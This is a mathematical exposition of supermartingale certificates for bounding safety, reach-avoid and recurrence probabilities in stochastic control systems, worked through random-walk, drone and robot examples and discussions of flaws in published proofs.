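Suppose that at each tick a controller removes a tenth of a drone's height error $x$, and a gust then adds a normally distributed error with variance 1. The drone fails if the error reaches 10 in either direction. With $V(x)=x^2/100$, the expected next value is $0.81V+0.01$, so the bound for 100 ticks starting from $x=0$ is 0.63. With $V(x)=x^4/10{,}000$, the bound is 0.18. The true probability is less than 0.002. Santoyo and colleagues also report that polynomials of higher degree tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

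We can get a much tighter bound by letting the function depend on the time left. Write $V(x,k)$ for its value at state $x$ with $k$ steps to go. It must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 outside $I$, and on $I$ the expected value of $V(\cdot,k-1)$ after one step must be at most $V(x,k)$. Then $V(s_0,T)$ bounds the probability of leaving $I$ within $T$ steps, by the same proof. The rule with the constant is the special case where the function is $V(x)+ck$. On the walk, $V(x,k)=1.123^k\times 0.6^x$ satisfies these conditions, because one step multiplies $0.6^x$ by 1.1227 in expectation. Starting from 100 with 200 steps to go, the bound on the failure probability is below $10^{-12}$, compared with 0.98 from the straight line.

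*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) derives functions of this kind from dynamic programming. The exact probability with $k$ steps left is the expected value of the exact probability with $k-1$ steps left, and a certificate replaces these equations with inequalities. The paper concerns reaching a goal while staying safe, but the same idea applies here. This approach needs a separate function for each number of steps left, unless a formula like the one above covers them all.

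### Sharper bounds when the steps are limited

Control engineers often start from a safety margin $h$, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is positive while the system is safe. To turn the margin into a certificate, they set $V=1-h/B$, which is non-negative only if $h$ never exceeds $B$. A distance has no upper limit, so they have to cap it. For example, the straight line used for the walk is $1-h/100$, where the margin $h(x)=x$ is capped at 100, which causes the kink.

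Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, remove the need for a cap by using Freedman's inequality in place of Ville's. They make two assumptions about each step. The margin may land at most $\delta$ below its expected next value, and the variance of its next value, given the present state, is at most $\sigma^2$. If the margin also falls by at most $c$ per step in expectation, the probability of failing within $T$ steps is at most

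$$\left(\frac{v}{a+v}\right)^{a+v}e^{a},\qquad a=\frac{h(s_0)-cT}{\delta},\quad v=\frac{\sigma^2T}{\delta^2},$$

as long as $a$ is not negative. Only upper limits on $\delta$ and $\sigma^2$ enter the formula, so the bound survives a change in the distribution of the noise that respects these limits and the condition on the expected margin.

For the walk, $h(x)=x$ needs no cap. It rises on average, so $c=0$. A downward step lands 1.02 below the expected value, and the variance is 0.9996. The table compares the resulting bound with the earlier ones, all for a walk starting at 100.

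| Steps | Line with constant | Line with contraction | Freedman's inequality | Exponential $(49/51)^x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.39 | $2\times10^{-17}$ | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.63 | $4\times10^{-10}$ | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | none | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | none | above 0.999 | 0.085 | 0.018 |

Freedman's inequality gives by far the tightest of these bounds for short missions, but after about 1,200 steps the exponential certificate gives a tighter one. With $c=0$, Freedman's formula ignores the upward drift, so its bound rises towards 1 as the variance of the steps adds up.

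Both methods use an exponential function, though they look different. To prove Freedman's inequality, we take an exponential of the accumulated loss of margin, correct it for the accumulated variance, and show that the result is a non-negative supermartingale. We then apply the freezing argument as before and choose the exponent that makes the bound smallest.

Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as sharp as the one from Ville's inequality with a capped margin when $\lambda\delta\ge\sigma^2T$ and $\lambda\le B-2.6\,\delta$, where $\lambda=h(s_0)-cT$ is the starting margin less the expected loss. These conditions are not necessary, and the paper's plots show that the new bound is also sharper in some cases where they fail.

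They also simulated a number that shrinks by 1% per step and receives a random push of size at most 1. The simulations ran for up to 400 steps and used three distributions of the push. The bound stayed well above the observed failure rates. A worst-case analysis of the same system guarantees only that the number never falls below $-100$, since it has to allow for a push of $-1$ at every step. Their larger example is a simplified model of a two-legged robot that walks around an obstacle. The margin there is the distance to the obstacle, so the rule based on Ville's inequality does not apply without a cap on the margin.

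### Continuous time and the infinitesimal generator

A continuous-time system has no next step, so the infinitesimal generator replaces the post-expectation. Applied to $V$ at a state, the generator gives the rate at which the expected value of $V$ starts to change from that state. This rate is the limit of the expected change in $V$ over a short time, divided by that time, as the time shrinks to zero. The condition $PV\le V$ becomes the requirement that this rate is at most 0 everywhere in $I$.

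Take a particle on a line that drifts at speed $\mu$ while continuous noise adds variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. The generator applied to $V$ is

$$\mu V'(x)+\tfrac12\sigma^2V''(x).$$

The first term is the ordinary rate of change along the drift. The second arises because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards, since equal moves left and right increase its value more than they decrease it. With $\mu=0.02$ and $\sigma=1$, the particle behaves much like the random walk. For $V(x)=e^{-0.04x}$, the two terms are $-0.0008V$ and $+0.0008V$, which cancel. The probability of ever reaching 0 from 100 is therefore at most $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, as for the random walk.

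The finite-horizon rules also have continuous-time versions. Santoyo and colleagues show that if the expected value of $V$ rises at a rate of at most $\beta$, the probability of failure by time $T$ is at most $V(s_0)+\beta T$. If the rate is at most $-\alpha V+\beta$ with $\beta\le\alpha$, the bound improves to $1-(1-V(s_0))e^{-\beta T}$.

### A claim of certain safety that proved false

All these bounds leave some probability of failure. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to eliminate it for systems in continuous time. Let $h$ be a margin that is non-negative exactly on the safe states. The paper's Theorem 3 claimed that if the controller keeps the generator applied to $h$ at least $-h$ wherever $h>0$, a system that starts safe stays safe for ever with probability 1.

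Without noise, this is correct. A margin that shrinks at a rate no greater than its own size decays no faster than $e^{-t}$, so it never reaches 0. With noise, the condition limits only how fast the margin shrinks on average, so a random fluctuation can still carry the system into the unsafe region.

Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is a particle moving on a line by Brownian motion, with no drift or control, and the margin is its position, $h(x)=x$. The generator applied to $h$ is 0, which is at least $-x$ for positive $x$, so the theorem would imply that the particle's position never becomes negative. But at any later time its position has a normal distribution centred on its starting point, so it can be negative. From any positive start, Brownian motion reaches 0 with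 probability 1 and then crosses it, so the probability of staying safe forever is 0.

The proof has a subtle error. It picks a level $\theta$ of the margin and divides time into intervals at the moments when the margin crosses $\theta$, alternately upwards and downwards. It then shows by induction that the margin stays above a certain comparison process on each interval. These intervals cover all of time only if the crossing times grow without limit, and for Brownian motion they don't. Once the particle is at $\theta$, it crosses back and forth infinitely often within any time interval, however short, so all the crossing times in the list after the start coincide, and the proof covers only the time up to that moment.

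By then, So and colleagues note, five other papers had relied on the guarantee. A related one survives, for functions that grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region (reciprocal barrier functions). Its original proof used the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result in a different way. From it they derived a corrected condition for $h$ itself. If $\mu$ is now the drift of the margin and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise in it, the condition is

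$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{h}\;\ge\;-h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If the noise does not die out near the edge, $\sigma^2/h$ grows without limit there, and the push back towards safety has to grow with it. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had also observed that the control inputs must be unbounded at the edge.

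Even a push that grows without limit near the edge can be too weak to guarantee safety. For constant noise of strength 1, So and colleagues show that a push of $1/\sqrt{h}$ leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge, while a push of $1/h$ prevents it. No real motor can supply either push, so this method cannot guarantee the safety of a drone with limited thrust in gusts that do not weaken near the ground.

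The probability of failure can still be bounded. In discrete time, the counterpart of the refuted condition is that the expected next margin is at least $\alpha h$, for a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Cosner and colleagues show that if this holds and the margin never exceeds $B$, the system fails within $T$ steps with probability at most $1-\alpha^T h(s_0)/B$, which tends to 1 as $T$ grows. For continuous time, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives conditions under which the system is certain to stay safe, and a separate function that bounds the probability of staying safe.

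## Bounding the probability of reaching a goal without failing first

A robot that never moves meets any safety requirement because it never crashes, but it also never reaches its charger. To prove that a run reaches its goal, we need a function that keeps decreasing until the run gets there.

### Ranking supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale for a goal region is a non-negative function $V$ that falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon>0$ in expectation at every state outside the goal:

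$$PV(s)\le V(s)-\varepsilon.$$

If such a function exists, a run from $s_0$ reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$.

The proof starts from a construction that Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used in 2013. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the run reaches the goal, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. Stop the run at the goal, and add $\varepsilon$ to $V$ for every step taken so far:

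$$Y_n=V(X_{\min(n,T)})+\varepsilon\min(n,T).$$

Before the run arrives, the first term falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step in expectation and the second rises by exactly $\varepsilon$, so $Y_n$ is a supermartingale and its expected value is at most $V(s_0)$. Since $V$ is never negative, the expected value of $\min(n,T)$ is at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. As $n$ grows, this expected value increases to that of $T$, so the expected value of $T$ is also at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. Therefore $T$ is finite with probability 1.

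In the race between the tortoise and the hare, the tortoise's lead starts at 30 and shrinks by 1.5 per pass on average. The hare can finish at most 9 ahead, so adding 9 to the lead gives a non-negative function that starts at 39. The race therefore lasts at most $39/1.5=26$ passes on average, and at least $30/1.5=20$ because the lead has to fall by at least 30.

A ranking supermartingale must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at every step before the goal. Without a fixed amount, the proof can fail. If a counter runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, the function $1/x$ falls at every step, but the counter never reaches a goal at 0. With it, the expected time to reach the goal is finite, which Abate and colleagues (2021) call positive almost-sure termination. No ranking supermartingale can therefore exist for a goal that runs reach with probability 1 but in infinite expected time.

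### Adding a stochastic invariant

Suppose 0 is now the goal for the random walk with upward drift. From 10, the walk reaches it with probability 0.6703, so no ranking supermartingale can exist. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, dealt with such cases by requiring progress only inside a region that the run is unlikely to leave. Earlier methods used regions that no run can leave, which doesn't help here because the walk can reach every number from 10.

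The resulting rule needs a region $I$ and two functions, $V_0$ and $V_1$. $V_0$ makes $I$ a stochastic invariant, so the run leaves $I$ with probability at most $V_0(s_0)$. $V_1$ is non-negative and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in expectation at every state of $I$ outside the goal. The probability that the run reaches the goal before leaving $I$ is then at least $1-V_0(s_0)$.

To see why, suppose we stop the run when it reaches the goal or leaves $I$. By the ranking argument applied to $V_1$, the run stops with probability 1, and $V_0$ bounds the probability that it leaves $I$ before reaching the goal. If $I$ contains no unsafe state, the rule proves a reach-avoid requirement.

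For the walk, we can take $I=\{0,\dots,y-1\}$ for some cut-off $y$, with

$$V_0(x)=\frac{1-(49/51)^x}{1-(49/51)^y},\qquad V_1(x)=y-x,\qquad \varepsilon=0.02.$$

Here $V_0(x)$ is the exact probability of reaching $y$ before 0. The function $V_1$ is the distance to the cut-off, which shrinks by 0.02 per step on average because of the upward drift. (Beyond $y$, we can set $V_1$ to 0.) We use $V_1$ only to show that the walk cannot stay between 0 and $y$ forever, so it can fall even as the walk moves away from its goal.

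| Cut-off $y$ | Bound on reaching 0 from 10 | Bound on expected steps to 0 or $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 0.6702 | 9,500 |

When 0 counted as failure, cutting the walk off at 50 gave a failure probability of 0.62, a dangerous underestimate. With 0 as the goal, the same number is a valid lower bound on the probability of success.

The region has to be bounded here. If $I$ contained every non-negative number, the walk could never leave it, and a valid $V_1$ would imply that the walk reaches 0 with probability 1, but about a third of runs drift upwards forever. With the cut-off at $y$, these runs leave $I$, and $V_0$ bounds the probability of leaving. Some runs that pass $y$ would later return to 0, but they also count as leaving $I$, so the bound is always slightly too low. This error shrinks by a factor of about 55 for each 100 added to $y$. An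 unbounded region works well in other systems. For example, if the walk went down with probability 0.51 instead, $I$ could contain all non-negative numbers, with $V_0=0$ and $V_1(x)=x$.

The two functions also give a crude lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps without failing first. By Markov's inequality, the run is still undecided after $n$ steps with probability at most $V_1(s_0)/(\varepsilon n)$, and we subtract this from the bound that has no step limit. With $y=50$, this proves that the walk reaches 0 within 100,000 steps with probability at least 0.60, though it actually reaches 0 within 1,000 steps with probability about 0.59.

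Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Certificates for Quantitative Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, asked whether suitable regions and functions always exist. They note that one can hope only for completeness relative to some other assumption, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program ends with at least a given probability. According to *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024), they assumed a complete rule for proving that a program ends with probability 1, which nobody had at the time. Ranking supermartingales do not provide one, because they miss programs that end with probability 1 but have infinite expected running time. The 2024 paper gives complete rules for proving that a program ends with probability 1 and that it ends with at least a given probability.

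### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A single function can do both jobs. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a reach-avoid supermartingale as a function $V$ with these properties, for some level $\beta>1$:

- $V(s)\ge 0$ at every state,
- $V(s)\le 1$ at every initial state,
- $V(s)\ge\beta$ at every unsafe state,
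- $PV(s)\le V(s)-\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, at every state outside the goal where $V(s)\le\beta$.

The system then reaches the goal without failing first with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. To prove this, we stop the run when it reaches the goal or when $V$ reaches $\beta$. Until then, $V$ is a ranking supermartingale, so the run stops with probability 1. By Ville's inequality, $V$ reaches $\beta$ with probability at most $1/\beta$. Every other run that stops has reached the goal without visiting an unsafe state, because $V$ is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state.

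Proving a success probability of 99% requires $\beta$ to be 100, and proving 99.9999% requires 1,000,000. How hard it is to reach such levels depends on the system. Suppose a robot moves like the walk along a corridor with a stairwell at 0 and a charger at 400 metres. An exponential certificate $b^{x-s}$, with start $s$ and $b$ slightly above $49/51$, proves 99% if the robot starts at 116 metres and 99.9999% if it starts at 346 metres. Starting three times as far from the stairwell makes the failure bound 10,000 times smaller because the exponential changes by the same factor with every metre.

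No finite $\beta$ gives a success probability of exactly 1, so Žikelić and colleagues exclude that case unless there are no unsafe states. Without unsafe states, the condition with $\beta$ disappears, leaving an ordinary ranking supermartingale.

In principle, the rules with one and two functions prove almost the same bounds. Given a reach-avoid supermartingale $V$, we can take $I$ to be the states where $V<\beta$ and set $V_0=V/\beta$ and $V_1=V$. In the other direction, we can combine two functions into

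$$V=V_0+\delta V_1$$

for a small $\delta>0$. This falls by at least $\delta\varepsilon$ in expectation, and the failure bound rises by only $\delta V_1(s_0)$, plus an arbitrarily small amount for states where $V$ is exactly at the level.

In practice, the combined function is harder to check by computer. On the walk with the cut-off at 200, losing no more than 0.001 of probability requires $\delta$ to be about five millionths. The combined function then falls by only about one ten-millionth per step, so a small rounding error could hide the fall or make one appear where there is none. With two functions, $V_1$ falls by 0.02 per step, and it can be a straight line even though $V_0$ is an exponential. But there are more coefficients to find, and the engineer also needs a suitable region.

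### Reach-avoid certificates in continuous time

Replacing a continuous-time system with a discrete one can change its behaviour. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a state that decays at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, with constant noise. Halving the state at each step of one time unit makes it decay at a rate of 0.69 instead. The paper's certificates avoid this by using the infinitesimal generator, the rate at which the expected value of $V$ changes.

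*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) restates the reach-avoid part for systems whose laws don't change over time. As in discrete time, $V$ must be non-negative, at most 1 at the start, and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe set. It must also be twice continuously differentiable, and the generator applied to $V$ must be negative outside the goal and the unsafe set. The probability of reaching the goal without failing first is then again at least $1-1/\beta$. The generator condition needs no $\varepsilon$ because Kong and colleagues work on a closed and bounded set, where a continuous function that is negative everywhere has a largest value below zero.

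Neustroev and colleagues allow the goal and the unsafe set to move over time. They also allow the required rate of decrease to shrink, provided its total over all time is infinite. For example, the rate can be $1/(1+t)$ but not $1/(1+t)^2$, which has a finite total.

One of their examples is a quantity that grows at a rate of 0.4 while a controller adds noise proportional to its size:

$$dX=0.4X\,dt+\sigma X\,dW.$$

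Without noise, $X$ grows exponentially. With $\sigma=1$, it tends to 0 with probability 1, so the noise alone stabilises it. Suppose $X$ starts at 2, the goal is to fall to 1, and failure means reaching 10. Take $V(x)=x^{0.19}-0.999$ outside the goal. Inside the goal, $V$ only has to stay smooth and non-negative. Applying the generator to $V$ outside the goal gives $-0.00095\,x^{0.19}$, which is negative, and $V(10)$ is 3.88 times $V(2)$. Rescaling $V$ to equal 1 at the start therefore gives $\beta=3.88$ and a success probability of at least 0.74. The true value is 0.75. Subtracting 0.999 leaves the result of applying the generator unchanged but increases $V(10)/V(2)$. Without the subtraction, the bound would be 0.26.

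The paper also claims that once the system has settled in the goal, it stays there forever with probability at least $1-a/b$, where $a<b$ are two lower levels of $V$. The states where $V\le b$ must lie inside the goal, and the generator must be negative in the goal wherever $V$ is above $a$. But these conditions allow $V$ to rise in expectation where it is below $a$, so a run can return to level $a$ repeatedly, with a new chance to escape each time.

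A particle pulled towards 0 in constant noise, $dX=-X\,dt+dW$, shows the problem. For $V(x)=x^2$ the generator gives $1-2x^2$, which is at most $-1$ when $V\ge1$. With $a=1$ and $b=10$, the rule would give a probability of at least 0.9 that the particle stays within 4 of the origin forever. But the particle eventually leaves every bounded region with probability 1. The paper assumes that the noise vanishes at the system's resting point, which excludes this particle, but the pendulum in its experiments has constant noise. The claim would hold if $V$ also never increased in expectation where $V<a$. The reach-avoid bound does not depend on this step.

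### Certificates that depend on the steps left

The probability of arriving in time can be much smaller than that of arriving eventually. From 10, the walk reaches 0 within 100 steps with probability about 0.26. Mazouz and colleagues bound such probabilities with a function $R(x,k)$ that underestimates the probability of success from state $x$ with $k$ steps left. In its simplest form, their rule requires that

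- $R(x,k)\le 1$ in the goal and $R(x,k)\le 0$ at unsafe states, for every $k$,
- $R(x,0)\le 0$ at all other states, because no time is left to arrive,
- $R(x,k)$ is at most the expected value of $R(\cdot,k-1)$ after one step, at every safe state outside the goal.

The probability of success within $H$ steps is then at least $R(s_0,H)$. The true probabilities satisfy these conditions with equality, and induction on $k$, starting from $k=0$, shows that $R$ never exceeds them.

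Mazouz and colleagues search for $R$ among non-negative polynomials, which creates a difficulty. On the unsafe set, $R$ would have to be exactly 0, but a polynomial in one variable that is 0 on an interval is 0 everywhere. They therefore let $R(x,k)$ be as large as $a_k$ on the unsafe set and $1+a_k$ in the goal, and allow an error $e_k$ in each one-step comparison. The bound becomes

$$R(s_0,H)-a_H-(e_1+\dots+e_H).$$

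The paper also proposes a less computationally demanding certificate that uses one function $R(x)$ for all times but omits the condition for $k=0$. Without that condition, the certificate doesn't ensure that the system reaches the goal. On the walk with 0 as the goal and no unsafe states, the constant function 1 satisfies every remaining condition, so the certificate would wrongly guarantee success with probability 1 within any number of steps, even zero. The bound is valid over unlimited time if every run is certain to end up in the goal or the unsafe set, but that assumption isn't enough for a fixed number of steps.

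In experiments, the time-varying certificates gave higher bounds with polynomials of much lower degree. The table shows some results for a fixed number of steps, with the degree and computing time in brackets.

| System | Steps | One polynomial | Time-varying | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 20 | 0.89 (24; 71 s) | 0.95 (10; 58 s) | 0.96 |
| Aircraft model | 30 | 0.70 (24; 406 s) | 0.99 (6; 1,124 s) | 0.99 |
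| Temperature of two rooms | 10 | 0.57 (12; 416 s) | 0.81 (8; 453 s) | 0.85 |
| Temperature of three rooms | 10 | 0.05 (8; 5,148 s) | 0.74 (6; 5,989 s) | 0.82 |

The 0.96 for the linear system comes from simulations of 100 steps. On another example with a horizon of 50 steps, a time-varying certificate of degree 4 gave a bound of 0.62, while an earlier method by Xue needed degree 18 to reach 0.61. Time-varying certificates take longer to compute. For a fixed degree, the worst-case computing time grows with the cube of $H+1$, which is an almost 30,000-fold increase for 30 steps, although the measured increase was far smaller.

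These bounds are less secure than the rule itself. A non-negative polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit in some direction, so it cannot stay below $a_k$ everywhere outside a bounded safe region. The experiments therefore use a smaller unsafe set. In the simplest test, the safe region runs from 1 to 3 and the unsafe set is only the interval from 3.0 to 3.3. Normally distributed noise can carry a run past that interval in a single step, to states where the conditions put no upper limit on $R$. Large values there can raise the expected value in the one-step check, which can let an invalid function pass. Limiting the size of the noise in the model, or using a function that stays small far from the safe region, could prevent this.

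## Bounding the probability of requirements on endless behaviour

A run satisfies a reachability requirement once it reaches the goal. If a robot must return to its dock again and again, no finite number of visits satisfies the requirement, because another visit is always due. The certificate for such a requirement can still be a function that we check one step at a time, but the function must be allowed to rise again after each visit.

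### Recurrence and persistence

Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties* (2016), used martingales to prove that recurrence (the run visits a set $T$ infinitely often) or persistence (the run stays in $T$ from some point on) holds with probability 1. Both proofs use a non-negative function $V$ that falls by at least a fixed $\varepsilon>0$ in expectation at every state outside $T$, but they place different conditions on $V$ inside $T$.

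For recurrence, $V$ may rise inside $T$. Outside $T$, $V$ is a ranking supermartingale with $T$ as the goal, so the run reaches $T$ with probability 1. $V$ is finite wherever the run goes next, so the same argument applies after each visit, and the run visits $T$ infinitely often with probability 1.

For persistence, $V$ must also not increase in expectation inside $T$. The total expected decrease over the whole run is then at most $V(s_0)$, so the run spends at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps outside $T$ on average. The number of steps outside $T$ is therefore finite with probability 1, and the run stays in $T$ after the last one.

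Suppose the random walk moves from 0 back to 1 instead of stopping. If it goes down with probability 0.51, the function $V(x)=x$ proves that it returns to 0 infinitely often, because $V$ falls by 0.02 on average at every positive state and rises only at 0. If it goes up with probability 0.51, the function $0.98^x$ proves that it eventually stays at 100 or above. This function never rises on average, and below 100 it falls by at least 0.000027 per step on average. A walk that starts at 10 therefore spends an average of at most about 30,000 steps below 100.

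A fair walk also returns to 0 infinitely often, but no function of this kind can prove it, because the expected time between visits is infinite. The most powerful certificates in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* cover such cases.

### Streett supermartingales

Many requirements mix recurrence and persistence. One is "even infinitely often, or negative from some time on", which the coin-flipping process in the 2024 paper by Abate and colleagues is certain to satisfy. (From 0, the process counts up through the positive numbers or runs down through the odd negative ones, each with probability one half.)

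The 2024 rule handles both halves of such a requirement with one function. A Streett pair $(A,B)$ requires the run to visit $A$ only finitely often or $B$ infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale for this pair is a non-negative function $V$ such that, for some positive constants $\varepsilon$ and $M$,

- $PV(s)\le V(s)-\varepsilon$ at every state in $A$ but not in $B$,
- $PV(s)\le V(s)+M$ at every state in $B$,
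- $PV(s)\le V(s)$ at every other state.

If such a function exists, the run satisfies the pair with probability 1. This rule is the recurrence rule for $B$ when $A$ contains every state, and the persistence rule for the states outside $A$ when $B$ is empty.

In the coin example, $A$ is the set of non-negative numbers and $B$ is the set of even numbers. The function $V$ that equals 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even ones meets all three conditions. It falls by 1 at each positive odd number and rises by 1 at each even number the process visits. Along the negative odd numbers it stays at 1, which is enough because the only requirement there is that it not rise.

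The proof uses a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let $V_t$, $U_t$ and $W_t$ be non-negative random quantities whose values are known at time $t$, and suppose that at every step

$$E(V_{t+1}\mid \text{the past})\;\le\; V_t-U_t+W_t.$$

$U_t$ is a required fall and $W_t$ is a permitted rise. The theorem states that, with probability 1, the sum of the falls $U_0+U_1+\dots$ is finite or the sum of the rises $W_0+W_1+\dots$ is infinite.

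To see why, suppose we stop the process just before the permitted rises would total more than some number $w$. Since $V_t$ is never negative, the expected total of the falls up to that moment is at most $V_0+w$. So, with probability 1, the falls have a finite total on every run whose rises never total more than $w$. Taking $w=1,2,3,\dots$ covers every run whose rises have a finite total.

For a Streett supermartingale, $U_t$ is $\varepsilon$ whenever the run is in $A$ but not in $B$, and $W_t$ is $M$ whenever it is in $B$. If a run visits $B$ only finitely often, its permitted rises sum to a finite amount, and so must its required falls. Since each fall is $\varepsilon$, there are only finitely many, so the run visits $A$ only finitely often, as the pair requires.

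By the same argument, the run visits states in $A$ but not in $B$ at most $(V(s_0)+kM)/\varepsilon$ times on average before its $(k+1)$-th visit to $B$. For a robot that must keep docking, this bounds the average total time it spends away from the dock before a given visit, but not the length of any single trip.

The constant $M$ makes the theorem easy to apply, but the conclusion does not depend on it. After each visit to $B$, the function has a finite value, and its expected value can only fall or stay level until the next visit. The expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is therefore finite, however large the last rise was.

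A requirement with several Streett pairs needs one function for each pair. Each pair then holds with probability 1, so all of them hold together with probability 1.

### From probability 1 to a probability bound

The conditions can fail at states that no run from the start ever visits. For example, suppose the coin process starts at a positive number and the requirement is only "even infinitely often". The function above would have to keep decreasing along the negative numbers, which a non-negative function cannot do. Abate and colleagues therefore let the engineer check the conditions only on a region that contains the start and that no run can leave, such as the positive numbers in this example.

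This does not help if the process starts at 0. It then goes negative with probability one half, and any region that it cannot leave must include negative numbers. In their 2025 paper, Abate and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing the region with a stochastic invariant, which runs may leave with a bounded probability. For $k$ Streett pairs, the quantitative rule needs a region $I$ and $k+1$ non-negative functions:

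- $V_0$ makes $I$ a stochastic invariant,
- each of $V_1,\dots,V_k$ meets the Streett conditions for its own pair at every state in $I$.

The requirement then holds with probability at least $1-V_0(s_0)$. For the coin process started at 0, let $I$ be the set of non-negative numbers, and let $V_0$ be $1/2$ at 0, $0$ at positive numbers and $1$ at negative numbers. With the same $V_1$ as before, the rule proves that the process is even infinitely often with probability at least $1/2$, which is the exact probability.

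The proof combines two statements. Let $E$ be the event that the run stays in $I$ forever, and let $L$ be the event that it satisfies the requirement. By the safety rule, $\Pr(E)\ge p$, where $p=1-V_0(s_0)$. Now stop the run when it leaves $I$, and count no falls or rises after that. The Robbins-Siegmund theorem applies to the stopped run, and a run that stays in $I$ never stops, so among the runs in $E$ the requirement holds with probability 1. If $p$ is positive, it follows that

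$$\Pr(L)\;\ge\;\Pr(L\cap E)\;=\;\Pr(E)\,\Pr(L\mid E)\;=\;\Pr(E)\;\ge\;p.$$

If $p$ is zero or negative, there is nothing to prove. This combination step works for any requirement that has a rule for probability 1, so the reach-avoid rule with two functions is another instance.

All the pairs share the region $I$ and the function $V_0$, so the bound does not weaken as the number of pairs grows. An engineer could instead certify each pair with its own region, but the overall failure bound would then be the sum of the bounds for each pair.

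For the corridor robot, which must never crash at 0 and must keep docking on the rail from 3 metres onwards, the automaton's one pair requires infinitely many visits to *docked*. Let $I$ contain all positions from 1 metre upwards, with the automaton in *seeking* or *docked*. On $I$ we take $V_0=(49/51)^x$ and, outside it, $V_0=1$. The other function is

$$V_1(x,\textit{seeking})=\max(1,\,4-x),\qquad V_1(x,\textit{docked})=0,$$

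with $V_1=0$ outside $I$. The tightest check is at 2 metres in *seeking*, where $V_1$ is 2 and its expected next value is $0.51\times1+0.49\times3=1.98$. So $\varepsilon=0.02$. In *docked*, $V_1$ rises by at most 1.98. The certificate proves that a robot starting at 2 metres meets the requirement with probability at least $1-(49/51)^2\approx0.077$, which is also the exact probability.

In general the bound is too low, because runs that leave $I$ and still satisfy the requirement count as failures. For shift-invariant requirements, Abate and colleagues proved in 2025 that a well-chosen region makes this loss as small as we like. Let $h(s)$ be the probability of satisfying the requirement from state $s$, and let $I$ be the set of states where $h$ exceeds a small number $\delta$. When a run leaves $I$, its remaining chance of satisfying the requirement is at most $\delta$, so the loss is at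 most $\delta$. We also need almost every run that stays in $I$ to satisfy the requirement. This follows from Lévy's zero-one law, by which $h$ tends to 1 along almost every run that satisfies the requirement and to 0 along almost every other run. Since $h$ stays above $\delta$ along a run that stays in $I$, its limit there cannot be 0.

The bounded regions used to prove that the walk reaches 0 were of this type, with $\delta=(49/51)^y$ for the cut-off $y$. In a finite Markov chain, some region gives the exact probability. But suitable functions $V_1,\dots,V_k$ may not exist even on a suitable region.

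### Settling above 100 without falling below 10

The 2025 paper applies the rule to a gambler whose money follows the upward-drifting walk. She must stay at 10 or above until she has settled at 100 or above for good:

$$(x\ge10)\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathsf{G}(x\ge100).$$

The automaton needs three states, *climbing*, *above* and *ruined*, and starts in *climbing*. A number from 10 to 99 leads to *climbing*, a number of 100 or more leads to *above*, and a number below 10 leads to *ruined*, which the automaton never leaves. The gambler succeeds if the automaton eventually stays in *above*, so the Streett pair is $(\{\textit{climbing},\textit{ruined}\},\emptyset)$.

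The region $I$ must exclude *ruined*, since $V_1$ would have to fall there forever. It contains the states with $x$ from 9 to 100 in *climbing*, and those with $x\ge99$ in *above*. The numbers overlap because the automaton lags the walk by one step. For example, a walk that has just moved from 100 to 99 is still in *above*. The functions are

$$V_0(x,q)=\left(\tfrac{49}{51}\right)^{x-9}\text{ on } I,\quad V_0=1\text{ elsewhere},\qquad V_1(x,q)=1-e^{-x}.$$

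$V_0$ is the exact probability of ever reaching 9, which is about 0.194 when the gambler starts from 50. The gambler therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.806, which the paper rounds down to 0.80.

The second function looks wrong at first, because it increases with $x$ while the walk drifts upwards. But its curve flattens so quickly that a step down loses more than a step up gains. One step changes it by $-0.52\,e^{-x}$ in expectation, so it falls everywhere. In *climbing*, it falls least at $x=100$, so we can take

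$$\varepsilon=V_1(100)-PV_1(100).$$

(The paper prints this difference with the sign reversed, which would make $\varepsilon$ negative.)

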